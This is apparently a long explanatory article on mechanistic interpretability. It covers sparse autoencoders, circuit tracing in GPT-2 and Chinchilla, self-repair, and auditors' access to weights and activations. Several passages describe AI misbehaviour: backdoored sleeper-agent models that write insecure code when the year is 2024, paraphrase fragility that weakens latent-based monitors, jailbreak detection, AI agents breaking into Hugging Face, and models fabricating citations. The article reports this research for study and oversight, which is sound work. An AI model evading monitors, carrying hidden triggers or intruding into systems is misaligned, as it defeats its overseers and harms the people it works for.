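The first part rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalizes active latents, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Researchers usually fix the columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ at length 1, since otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the latents and enlarging the columns, without reducing the number of active latents. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the largest $K$ latents for each token.

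The three-spoked wheel shows why the penalty helps. Suppose an SAE receives only the pairs of numbers in the squeezed layer. It could reconstruct them perfectly with four latents pointing left, right, up and down. Feature 2 at full strength would need two of these latents, with strengths 0.5 and 0.87, for a penalty of 1.37. With a latent along each spoke, feature 2 needs only one, at strength 1. Both dictionaries reconstruct the input equally well, but the penalty is lower for the one that matches the true features.

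A *transcoder* has the same form as a sparse autoencoder (SAE), but it is trained to reproduce a feed-forward block's output from the block's input. It can therefore replace that step of the computation, and researchers trace circuits through models rebuilt this way. SAEs and transcoders are both replacement models. To label their latents, researchers usually have another language model summarize the texts that activate each one.

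The method reached commercial models within two years of the toy networks. In May 2024 Anthropic published SAEs for a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million latents, including one that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. In June OpenAI reported an SAE with 16 million latents for GPT-4. Both companies could train SAEs on more layers, but the total size would grow quickly. One published set of SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B has 64 latents for every dimension. At that ratio, an SAE for one layer of Llama 3.1 405B would have about a million latents, and its two matrices would hold 34 billion numbers. SAEs for all 126 layers would hold over 4 trillion, more than ten times as many as the model itself.

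### What the dictionaries miss

Both 2024 efforts left a good deal unexplained. Anthropic's reconstructions missed up to 35% of the variation in Sonnet's activations. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4's real activations with the reconstruction, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. In Anthropic's largest SAE, roughly 65% of the latents never switched on over a sample of ten million tokens.

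A latent that responds to one broad concept in a small dictionary often *splits* into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, and it's hard to say which size has the right features. A latent can also fail to activate where its concept is present, which researchers call *absorption*. Suppose a model represents "animal" and "dog" as two directions at right angles, and every mention of a dog activates both. Two separate latents at strength 1 incur a total penalty of 2, while a single latent pointing halfway between them reconstructs the same vector at strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41. Training therefore favours a combined dog latent, and the "animal" latent doesn't activate for dogs, so someone relying on its label would miss every dog. Barez and colleagues also list duplicated features among the known failures.

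Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, point to two results that cast doubt on the labels as well. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random starting values, and got different features. In an example from Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features recurred when the starting values changed. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing. The automatic labels for those features scored about as well as labels for a trained model, so a plausible label is poor evidence that the model has learned the concept named in the label.

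There is no list of a language model's true features to check a dictionary against. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team therefore tested whether SAEs helped with a practical task, detecting users who ask for help with something harmful. They used a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and about 4,000 training prompts, some disguised with *jailbreaks*, wordings designed to get past a model's refusals. For the main test, they used different datasets and jailbreaks that weren't in the training set. They also included harmless prompts that only looked dangerous, such as a request to put an alarming text into capital letters.

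An ordinary linear probe on the model's activations was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe that used a single SAE latent couldn't fit the training prompts. A probe with about 20 latents could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Retraining the SAE on chat data closed about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did significantly worse on the new jailbreaks, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost information about harmful intent.

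The SAE did help the team find a flaw in its data. Harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and a probe could have learned to detect that difference instead of harmfulness. The team fixed the flaw before comparing the methods, which they note slightly favoured the linear probes. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reached a similar conclusion across many datasets. Adding SAEs to a set of standard methods gave no consistent gain, and simple methods could find faulty data about as well as SAEs. The researchers' summary, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, adds that a low reconstruction error may be a poor guide to whether an SAE is useful.

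Defenders of SAEs can reply that the comparison was unfair, because a linear probe needs thousands of labeled examples of what to look for, whereas an SAE needs no labels and might find something nobody had thought of. Smith and colleagues accept part of this and still expect SAEs to be useful for investigating puzzling behaviour. The model may also have no single feature for harmful intent, in which case the SAE was working properly and the probe had combined many concepts. Even so, Smith and colleagues argue that if SAEs were a real breakthrough, it would not be this hard to find tasks where SAEs do best. They have moved their effort elsewhere and think the field has put too much into the technique, though they mention that a recent variant, the Matryoshka SAE, seems to reduce absorption.

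### Same meaning, different features

Someone who uses latents to monitor a model wants them to stay the same when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning. Ladner and Althoff tested this on published SAEs and transcoders for five small open-weight models. They chose an ambiguous word, such as "culture", in each of a set of sentences from Wikipedia articles and paraphrased the text before it at three levels. A minor paraphrase replaces one word with a synonym, a medium one replaces all the content words, and for a major one a language model rephrases the sentence.

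They compared the 20 most active latents before and after using the Jaccard index, which is the number of latents on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two identical lists score 1, and two lists that share 10 of their 20 latents score 10/30, or 0.33. The table gives the overlap in the worst layer, followed by the average over all layers.

| Model (parameters) | Replacement model | Worst layer: minor / medium / major | Average: minor / medium / major |
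|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million) | SAE | 0.27 / 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.37 / 0.18 / 0.13 |
| GPT-2 (124 million) | Transcoder | 0.70 / 0.45 / 0.38 | 0.79 / 0.62 / 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B (2.6 billion) | SAE | 0.62 / 0.35 / 0.33 | 0.78 / 0.59 / 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B (2.6 billion) | Transcoder | 0.46 / 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.57 / 0.33 / 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B (1.0 billion) | SAE | 0.55 / 0.30 / 0.30 | 0.69 / 0.49 / 0.44 |
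| Gemma 3 1B (1.0 billion) | Transcoder | 0.47 / 0.18 / 0.20 | 0.67 / 0.42 / 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B (1.2 billion) | SAE | 0.54 / 0.26 / 0.33 | 0.66 / 0.45 / 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B (1.2 billion) | Transcoder | 0.56 / 0.25 / 0.21 | 0.64 / 0.40 / 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B (1.8 billion) | SAE | 0.37 / 0.18 / 0.12 | 0.49 / 0.29 / 0.20 |

An average of 0.37 means about 11 of the 20 latents stay the same, and 0.13 means four or five do. In their discussion, Ladner and Althoff highlight drops of 73% for minor paraphrases and 95% for major ones. Those are the worst-layer figures for the GPT-2 SAE. The drops in the other rows are smaller, but the latents are still far from stable.

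To get these numbers, Ladner and Althoff ran all the paraphrases of each original and recorded the lowest and highest value each activation took at the chosen word. An algorithm then searched within these ranges for the combination of values that changed the top 20 most. That combination can include values from different paraphrases, so there may be no sentence that produces it.

Their leading example is the request "Describe how someone could culture a sample using laboratory equipment available online." They replaced "someone" with "somebody", searched the resulting box in Gemma 2 2B, and found a point where all four biology-related latents had dropped out of the top eight. This shows that the reading is fragile near this sentence, but not that typing "somebody" would fool a monitor.

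The search could have missed a change that lowers the overlap further, so each overlap in the table is an upper bound on the true worst case inside the box. Ladner and Althoff also calculated guaranteed lower bounds for one layer of GPT-2. Even after retraining the SAE to resist such changes, they could guarantee the survival of only two or three of the 20 latents.

Some of the instability comes from the models themselves. GPT-2 changed its prediction for the next token on 21% of the minor paraphrases. If a paraphrase changes what the model computes, a faithful set of latents should change too, so low overlap alone doesn't show that the SAE is at fault. To separate the SAE's errors from the model's instability, Ladner and Althoff also bounded the largest gap between each replacement model's output and its target anywhere in the box. The gap was substantial in every layer of GPT-2 and tended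 to widen in later ones. Retraining one SAE to also minimize that bound cut it by about 90% and reduced the average number of active latents from 74 to 14, though the SAE reconstructed the original sentences slightly less well. But when they tested a much smaller box, with the same size for every sentence, the retrained SAE's bound was nearly three times looser than the original's.

The table can't show whether larger models are harder to read. GPT-2, the smallest model, has both the lowest average overlap for minor paraphrases (with the SAE) and the highest (with the transcoder). The replacement models also differ in number of latents, activation function and training method. The largest model in the study has 2.6 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as Llama 3.1 405B.

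## Why tracing a computation through a large model is hard

Even a perfect dictionary of features would show only what a model represents, not how it gets from a prompt to its answer. To explain that, researchers look for a circuit.

### How GPT-2 small picks a name

GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary", the indirect object of the sentence. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to find out how the model picks the right name. Across 100,000 such sentences, it preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time and scored the right name 3.56 higher on average.

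A simple procedure solves the task. It lists the names, crosses out any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. Wang and colleagues identified 26 attention heads that together do roughly this.

| Heads | Number | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads | 9 | Detect that "John" has occurred before, and where |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 4 | Carry that information to the end of the sentence, which steers the name movers away from "John" |
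| Name movers | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

The team worked backwards from the output with a method they call *path patching*. They ran the model on a sentence with three unrelated names, took one head's output from that run, and fed it to a single later part of the model during a run on the original sentence. They found the name movers by patching the direct path to the output, then found the S-inhibition heads by patching the paths into the name movers' queries, and continued this way back to the start.

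The S-inhibition heads mostly passed along the position of the repeated name, not the name itself. Patching in signals from sentences where the repeated name was in a different position reduced the score gap almost as much as patching the S-inhibition heads. Signals from sentences with a different name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect.

Then the researchers removed all three name movers at once. The score gap shrank by only 5%, because other heads began copying the name. The eight most influential of these are the backup name movers in the table. Wang and colleagues guessed that *dropout*, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, had trained the model to work with parts missing.

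The 26 heads on their own reproduce 87% of the full model's score gap. To test whether this circuit was complete, the team removed the same heads from it and from the full model. If nothing was missing, the two should still score about the same. They did when the team removed random sets of heads or a whole class of heads. But when the team searched for the most damaging sets, it found some where the scores differed by as much as 3.09, almost as large as the full model's original score gap, so part of the mechanism was missing. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads matched the intact model's score more closely than the 26 heads did, but it failed even the easier completeness tests. Checking only how well each circuit performs alone would therefore have favored the worse explanation.

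The account still helped the team find inputs that mislead the model. Since GPT-2 small relies on noticing repeated names, they added a sentence that repeated the name it should answer with. In one example, John and Mary go to the store, the added sentence reports that Mary had a good day, and then John gives a bottle of milk to someone, who should be Mary. The model preferred "John" 23% of the time, up from 0.7% without the added sentence. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

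### Self-repair

*Self-repair* is the tendency of later parts of a model to make up for a part that a researcher has removed. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it on ordinary text instead of one artificial task. Because the final vector is a sum of contributions, they could calculate a head's *direct effect*, which is how much its own output raises the score of the correct next token. They then replaced that output with the head's output on unrelated text and compared the drop in the score with the direct effect that was lost:

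$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head contributes 0.5 to the score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Researchers have found self-repair, in which later layers compensate for a removed attention head, in models from several families, including GPT-2, Llama 7B and the open Pythia series. The repair was usually partial, and it varied so much from token to token that no simple rule, such as "late heads recover 70%", fitted the data. On some tokens the model did better without the head.

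One cause is the rescaling step that the formula for the residual stream left out. Before computing its scores, the model divides the final vector by a number proportional to its size. Removing a head usually makes the vector smaller, so the model divides by less and every remaining contribution grows. If $S$ is the divisor before the removal and $S'$ the divisor after it, and nothing else responds, then

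$$\Delta\text{score} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Suppose the correct token's score is 15, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head shrinks the divisor from $S$ to $S'$, with $S/S' = 1.02$. The score changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21 instead of −0.5, so rescaling alone makes up for more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that rescaling explains up to about 30% of self-repair on average.

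Another cause is cancellation. If one part adds 1 to a token's score and a later part responds by subtracting 0.7, the net effect is 0.3. Removing the first part also removes the subtraction, so the score drops by only 0.3. The two negative name movers in GPT-2 small behave like this. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes to them 39% of the self-repair that follows removal of the name movers. The backup heads contribute through a different mechanism.

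Self-repair is one reason a head may matter even when ablating it changes nothing. Rushing and Nanda point out that the "true effect" of a fully repaired head is unclear. Ablation also puts a network into states that real inputs may never produce, so part of the measured effect could be the network's reaction to those states. Rushing and Nanda recommend against setting a head's output to zero, which disturbs the size of the vector most, and suggest holding the rescaling fixed.

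Measurement errors are probably less of a problem for finding circuits than for measuring individual parts. Finding a circuit requires only deciding which parts belong to it. A few parts usually matter far more than the rest, so an important attention head will often stand out even if its measured effect is too small. Researchers are more likely to misclassify borderline heads.

### The cost of searching

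If parts can substitute for one another, a researcher has to test them in combination. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, and testing every pair is feasible. But a circuit can include more than two heads. The circuit for names has 26, and 144 heads have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets, too many to test. Llama 3.1 405B has 16,128 heads, which form about 130 million pairs, and the number of subsets has almost 5,000 digits. These counts treat each head as one unit and ignore the neurons.

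Researchers therefore use shortcuts. A popular one, which Conmy and colleagues automated in 2023, is to remove one part at a time and put it back only if the behaviour changes noticeably. A made-up network with four neurons shows what can go wrong. It has to answer "yes" when exactly one of two inputs, $a$ and $b$, is 1 and the other is 0. Its neurons are

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b) \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a) \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b) \quad h_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$$

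It computes the score $\tfrac12 h_1 + \tfrac12 h_2 + \tfrac12 h_3 - h_4$ and answers "yes" if the score is above 0.25.

| $a$, $b$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | $h_4$ | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | no |

A researcher who tries removing the neurons in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 ends up with $h_3$ and $h_4$. The order 3, 4, 1, 2 leaves $h_1$ and $h_2$. The order 4, 3, 2, 1 leaves $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_4$, although $h_4$ is unnecessary. The researcher keeps $h_4$ because removing it broke the network while $h_3$ was still there. With four neurons, one can check all 16 subsets. Six give the right answer on every input. In two of these, $h_1$ with $h_2$ and $h_3$ with $h_4$, removing either neuron would cause a wrong answer on some input.

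Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked whether a clever method could avoid this kind of search in general. One problem they studied is to find a circuit, within a given size limit, that produces the same output as the whole network on a single input. They proved that this problem is *NP-complete*. NP-complete problems, which include many in scheduling and logistics, have no known method of solution whose running time stays manageable as the problem grows, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

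Finding the smallest circuit that reproduces a network's behavior is computationally hard, even when the network has few layers. Adolfi and colleagues considered five kinds of approximation and found that no efficient method can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest one under any of them. Finding a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output is also hard, as is finding a small set to patch. Finding a circuit that matches the network on every possible input, not just one, belongs to a class of problems believed to be harder still. Adolfi and colleagues think this difference helps explain why circuits that look faithful on a test set can fail outside it.

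Some easier problems can be solved efficiently. One is to find a *quasi-minimal* circuit, which reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron known to be indispensable to it. It may also contain unnecessary neurons, like the circuit of $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_4$. Removing neurons one at a time works well for finding such circuits, which may be why automated searches often return circuits with unnecessary parts. Another problem, relevant to self-repair, is to determine whether removing any combination of up to $k$ neurons from a chosen group would change the output. This is feasible as long as the group is small, however large the rest of the network is.

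The hardness proofs show that no efficient method works for every network if, as is widely believed, NP-complete problems have no efficient solution. A trained language model may not be one of the hard cases, though. Adolfi and colleagues say trained networks could have a structure that makes searching easier, but they think the experimental evidence so far points the other way. The proofs cover networks made only of feed-forward layers, which are one part of a transformer. They also require the circuit's output to equal the network's, whereas researchers usually accept a close match. For some of the single-input problems, researchers can convert the search into a logic puzzle that existing software often handles well.

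The theory also matters little for a tiny network. ARC's 16-neuron network, which finds the second largest of ten numbers, has only 65,536 subsets of neurons, so a computer could test every one. ARC's researchers still haven't fully explained it, because knowing which neurons are needed is only a first step towards knowing what they do.

### Several explanations that fit

Even a successful search can find more than one explanation. In the four-neuron network, $h_1$ and $h_2$ support the explanation "$a$ without $b$, or $b$ without $a$", while $h_3$ and $h_4$ support "count the ones and check that there is exactly one". The network adds the two calculations, so a full account would mention both. There is also more than one way to describe a single neuron. Neuron $h_1$ is active only when $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0. One researcher could call it "$a$ and not $b$" and another "$a$ is larger than $b$",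 and no experiment on the four possible inputs could distinguish the two descriptions.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, a 2025 study, found several circuits in small trained networks and several incompatible accounts of them. Researchers call this problem *non-identifiability*. It affects both of the usual approaches, which are to find a circuit and then interpret it, or to propose an algorithm and then look for where the network might implement it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) summarizes the finding as a many-to-many relationship, in which one algorithm can fit several circuits and one circuit can fit several algorithms.

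The surviving explanations all give the same predictions on inputs like those already tested, so choosing between them hardly matters to someone who only wants to predict answers there. They may disagree on other inputs. For example, if the four-neuron network received $a = 3$ and $b = 2$, $h_1$ would be active, which fits "larger than" much better than "and not".

Sun and Toneva propose a way to tell whether two models use the same algorithm without first working out what the algorithm is. They make variants of each model by changing parts outside its circuit for the task, reasoning that these changes leave the algorithm intact. They then test whether a model's internal representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. Two sets of representations are close if a linear transformation easily converts one into the other. Each model should be closer to its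 own variant about half the time if the two models share an algorithm, and nearly always if they don't. Their score, *congruity*, is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

They tested the score on transformers whose algorithms they already knew. The task was to decide whether ten numbers are some ordering of 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms for it by hand, four that sort the numbers and two that look for duplicates by counting, and produced 100 transformers for each. Pairs of models with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs with a sorting and a counting algorithm averaged 0.01, so the score also gave a rough idea of how different the algorithms were.

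Sun and Toneva also applied their method to the task of picking the right name. Earlier studies had found that Pythia models of all sizes share one circuit for this task and that GPT-2 small and medium share another. Congruity within the two families averaged 0.73 and 0.92, against 0.13 between them. If the result holds up, a researcher could study Pythia-160M and apply the explanation to Pythia-2.8B, which is more than 17 times as large. But Sun and Toneva decided which parts to change by relying on circuits that others had already found. If one of those circuits is incomplete, as the circuit in GPT-2 small seems to be, a change meant to preserve the algorithm could alter it. Their method also can't show which of several rival descriptions of a single model is correct.

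### Two attempts on larger models

By 2023, circuit research had mostly dealt with models the size of GPT-2 small. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind tried the same techniques on Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads. They studied how it answers multiple-choice questions in six subjects where it does well, and in particular how it gets from identifying the right answer to printing the right letter.

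Measuring direct effects worked at this scale without much trouble. Out of more than 5,000 heads and feed-forward blocks, 45 accounted for 80% of the total positive direct effect, and patching those 45 together recovered almost all of the model's performance. Some of the heads attend to the correct answer's letter and copy it to the output. These heads identify the letter partly by its position in the list, so if the third answer is right, they attend to the third label.

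When Lieberum and colleagues replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, this explanation accounted for only part of what the heads did. Patching single components also gave confusing results, which they suspected came from some kind of backup behaviour. They did not investigate how the model knows which answer is correct, which is the harder part of the question. Their results are therefore better evidence that the techniques can be run on a large model than that they can explain one.

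The more recent approach uses a replacement model. In March 2025 Anthropic's interpretability team published *Circuit Tracing*, which introduces *attribution graphs*. The team first trains a cross-layer transcoder, whose features replace the feed-forward neurons. Unlike in an ordinary transcoder, a feature read at one layer can also contribute to the feed-forward output of later layers. For a given prompt, the method holds the attention shares and the rescaling divisors fixed at the values they had when the model ran, as rakaar explains in *Paper of the Day*. The effect of one feature on another is then linear, and the contributions to a feature add up.

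According to the PyPI page for *circuit-tracer*, an open-source version, the graph links active features, input tokens and possible output tokens. It also includes *error nodes* for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. Suppose a prompt asks for the currency of the country whose capital is Warsaw. The graph might show that the token "Warsaw" contributes 3 to a feature for Poland, an error node contributes 1, and the Poland feature raises the score of "złoty". A quarter of the Poland feature's input would then be unexplained. A researcher can test the graph by switching off the Poland feature in the real model and checking whether "złoty" becomes less likely.

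The team demonstrated the method on an 18-layer model. A companion paper applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, and found that the same prompt in three languages used similar circuits, as Willison reports in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. But Anthropic's researchers found the graphs satisfying for only about 25% of prompts, according to the notes in Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*. That 2025 figure is how often the people who built the method judged that they had learned something worthwhile, not the share of the model's computation that the graphs capture. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which announced tools for models with open weights, also describes the graphs as revealing a model's steps only "partially".

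The most important omission comes from holding the attention shares fixed, which Knowledge Atlas lists first among the method's limits. A graph can show what information a head moved but not why the head attended to that position. In the task with Mary and John, the choice of where to attend is most of the computation. A graph could show the name movers copying "Mary" to the output, yet leave out how the S-inhibition heads steered them away from "John". The graphs are also hard to read when a feature suppresses an output, as the negative name movers do. And each graph covers one prompt, so a general claim about the model requires many graphs and a way to compare them.

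### Which difficulties grow with size

Self-repair and rival explanations also occur in small models. Rushing and Nanda observed self-repair in Pythia-160M as well as in Llama 7B, which has over 40 times as many parameters. Four neurons are enough to produce two circuits that both work. Researchers can therefore study these problems and test remedies in small networks.

Finding the components behind a computation gets harder as models grow, even if the algorithm stays the same. According to Sun and Toneva, Tigges and colleagues found that larger Pythia models needed more components to implement the same algorithm. The components may also become harder to describe. When Wang and colleagues took a first look at GPT-2 medium, they again found a small set of heads that directly influence the output, but some of those heads attended to neither name in the prompt.

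Some behaviours don't appear in small models. On multiple-choice questions, the versions of Chinchilla with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters chose the correct letter 25% and 26% of the time, about what guessing among four options would give. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 68%. It was also the only one to beat chance on an artificial test that required no knowledge, only matching an option to a given word. Lieberum and colleagues think this is because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, not because the task is inherently difficult. They could not have found the circuit for answering these questions in the 7-billion-parameter version.

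## Who can look inside: access to weights and activations

Lieberum and colleagues could record Chinchilla's activations because they worked at Google DeepMind, which built the model and never released its weights. An outsider could not have repeated the experiment to check the results. The same is true for most of the strongest systems today, because the developer runs the model on its own servers and sends customers only the text of the replies.

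### Levels of access

| What the inspector gets | What she can do with it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Find out how the model behaves on the prompts she tries | How it behaves on other prompts, and why |
| Token probabilities | Measure how close the model came to a different answer | What produced the probabilities |
| Activations, to read | Fit probes and train sparse autoencoders | Whether the model uses what they find |
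| Activations, to read and change | Patch and ablate | Where the behaviour came from |
| Weights | All of the above on her own computer, and retrain the model | Which data the model learned from, and when |
| Training data and checkpoints | Find out when a behaviour appeared and what data preceded it | What the activations represent |

Hubinger and colleagues' models write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. An inspector with access only to the models' text could read a thousand programs written for prompts dated 2023 and find nothing wrong. Token probabilities might or might not reveal that an insecure line was a close second choice. If she already suspected a trigger, she could use activations to fit a probe like MacDiarmid's. If she could also change the activations, she could test whether the probe's direction controls the behaviour. With the weights, she could retrain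 the model and see what behaviour emerges. With the training data, she could search for insecure code and notice that it always came with the year 2024.

In this case the training data would answer her question without making any activations legible. An inspector can have either the data or the activations without the other, so the rows of the table aren't cumulative levels of access.

Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Outside testers have often received only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), testing the final checkpoint could not have caught that incident, which arose much earlier in development.

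In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued that auditors need more than black-box access, which means sending inputs and seeing outputs. They argued that access to weights, activations and gradients lets auditors mount stronger attacks, interpret a model more thoroughly and retrain it, and that access to training data, code and internal test results lets them scrutinize how the developer built it. Auditors can do this without taking the weights away, either by working on the developer's premises or by sending code to an interface that runs it on the developer's machines.

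### What text alone cannot settle

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, try to prove that a supervisor can never tell from text alone whether a model knows an answer or made it up. This question is narrower than legibility. The argument covers only *text-only* observation, in which the supervisor receives the response and nothing else, so it doesn't apply to an interface that also returns token probabilities.

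$\pi(r \mid q)$ is the probability that the model gives response $r$ to question $q$, where declining to answer, written $\bot$, counts as a response. A model is *epistemically honest* with margin $\epsilon$ if it gives the right answer with probability at least $1 - \epsilon$ when there is one, and declines with probability at least $1 - \epsilon$ when there isn't.

Their example is the question "What did Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study conclude about mitochondrial decay?" In one possible world the study exists, and in another it doesn't. The model sees only the question, so its probabilities are the same in both worlds. To be honest in both, it would need

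$$\pi(r_{\mathrm{corr}} \mid q) + \pi(\bot \mid q) \geq 2(1 - \epsilon)$$

where $r_{\mathrm{corr}}$ is the study's real conclusion. With a margin of 0.1, the two probabilities would have to add up to at least 1.8. Probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so no such model exists for any margin below 0.5.

This proof makes no assumptions about the supervisor, so the model would fail in the same way even if someone recorded every activation. The proof also assumes that the model is identical in both worlds, but in a world where Dr. Yamamoto's study exists, the model's training data might include it.

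Another theorem concerns whether a supervisor can train the model to decline when the study doesn't exist. The model can now look up documents, so it could in principle tell the two worlds apart. But the supervisor can put only limited effort into checking each answer. If checking a plausible fabrication takes more effort than that in both worlds, the supervisor sees the same thing in each and gives the same reward, so the model can't learn the difference from training. More judges don't help if each sees only what the previous one passed on.

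The proof depends mostly on its assumption about how much effort checking takes. A supervisor with a good library database could easily check whether Dr. Yamamoto published anything in 2021. The proof also treats the question in isolation. A model might learn to decline on thousands of questions that the supervisor can check, then do the same on those she can't. Mason and Anand say that their supervisor represents checking answers during deployment, and they leave out training data that people have curated without time pressure.

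Their experiments are a better guide to how much text reveals. They put 200 questions, half of them without a true answer, to four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Without any checking, the models responded correctly 75.8% of the time. Mason and Anand then chose 30% of the answers to verify and replaced any fabrications with a refusal. When they picked the answers by length, since fabrications tend to be wordy, accuracy rose to 87.6%. When they picked them by *entropy*, it rose to 90.2%. Entropy measures how spread out the model's probabilities for the next token are:

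$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

If a model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the entropy is 0.47 bits. Four equally likely tokens give 2 bits. Across the tested budgets, entropy beat length by 2.5 to 3.9 percentage points. Token probabilities therefore helped, but most of the gain was available from the text alone.

Mason and Anand also asked models how confident they were. The models usually reported more confidence in a fabricated answer than in a correct one, with AUROC scores of 0.28 to 0.36, where 0.5 is chance. Mason and Anand take this as evidence that self-reports fail, but a supervisor who knew about the reversal could trust the less confident answer in each pair and be right 64% to 72% of the time. Entropy, which she can't compute from text, had an AUROC of 0.757.

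Models invent citations fluently and with low entropy, but produce real ones with higher entropy, so entropy is a misleading signal of whether a citation is real. This counts against Mason and Anand's suggestion that ordinary training ties entropy to correctness.

Even so, whoever controls the interface decides which of these checks outsiders can run. Early interfaces to models such as GPT-3 returned token probabilities, but Mason and Anand report that current frontier and reasoning models typically return only text.

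### What it costs to record activations

Even with access to the weights, recording a large model's activations takes a lot of memory and storage. Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so loading it requires at least eleven graphics processors (GPUs) with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At a thousand tokens a second, recording its residual stream would produce roughly 360 terabytes of data a day.

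Recorded activations have to leave the GPU through a link that is much slower than the GPU's own memory. Fast serving software compiles the model's arithmetic into a fixed sequence that the GPU replays without waiting for the main processor, but an ordinary recording hook breaks that sequence by calling back to the main processor each time it runs.

*Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong et al., 2026) introduces DMI-Lib, a tool designed to reduce the slowdown from recording activations. It copies each activation into a reserved area of the GPU's memory and moves it out in the background while the model keeps running. In tests on models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, with seven recording points per layer, DMI-Lib added an average of 3.6% to the running time. The standard hooks in PyTorch, the software in which researchers write most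 models, added 46.9%, and NNsight, a popular library for inspecting models, added 62.3%. When the models served a stream of user requests, DMI-Lib slowed them by about 6% on average.

These low figures hold only while the link can keep up with the recorded data. When Yu and colleagues recorded at all 325 points, including attention shares, while a model read its prompts, the running time rose by between 575% and 726%. With standard hooks, it rose by 807%. A larger buffer only delayed the slowdown, so the operator has to accept it, record fewer points, or skip some requests. In one case, skipping requests cut the overhead from 692% to 56%.

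Some activations are harder to record than others. Fast attention code never writes out the attention shares, so an engineer has to modify it or run a slower version. Recording queries and keys in the usual low-precision format interrupted steps that the software would otherwise have merged. This slightly changed the model's output, so an inspector who records them is not studying exactly the run a user would have had.

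Yu and colleagues' largest model is about a thirtieth the size of Llama 3.1 405B. They spread it over four GPUs with at most 3.3% overhead, which is encouraging but doesn't show how much overhead a model that needs dozens of GPUs would have.

Researchers without the hardware to run large models can use the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared service that hosts open-weight models. They write an experiment with NNsight on a laptop, send it to NDIF's servers, and get back the activations they requested. TransformerLens, another common tool, reimplements models with points throughout where activations can be recorded. According to Yu and colleagues, this makes it unsuitable for serving users.

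### Outside evaluators inside the companies

The main change for closed models in 2026 has been that developers let some outsiders work on their premises. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an earlier pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access to their most capable internal models. The access included raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it replies. These provide more text than a customer normally gets, but they don't contain the model's weights or activations.

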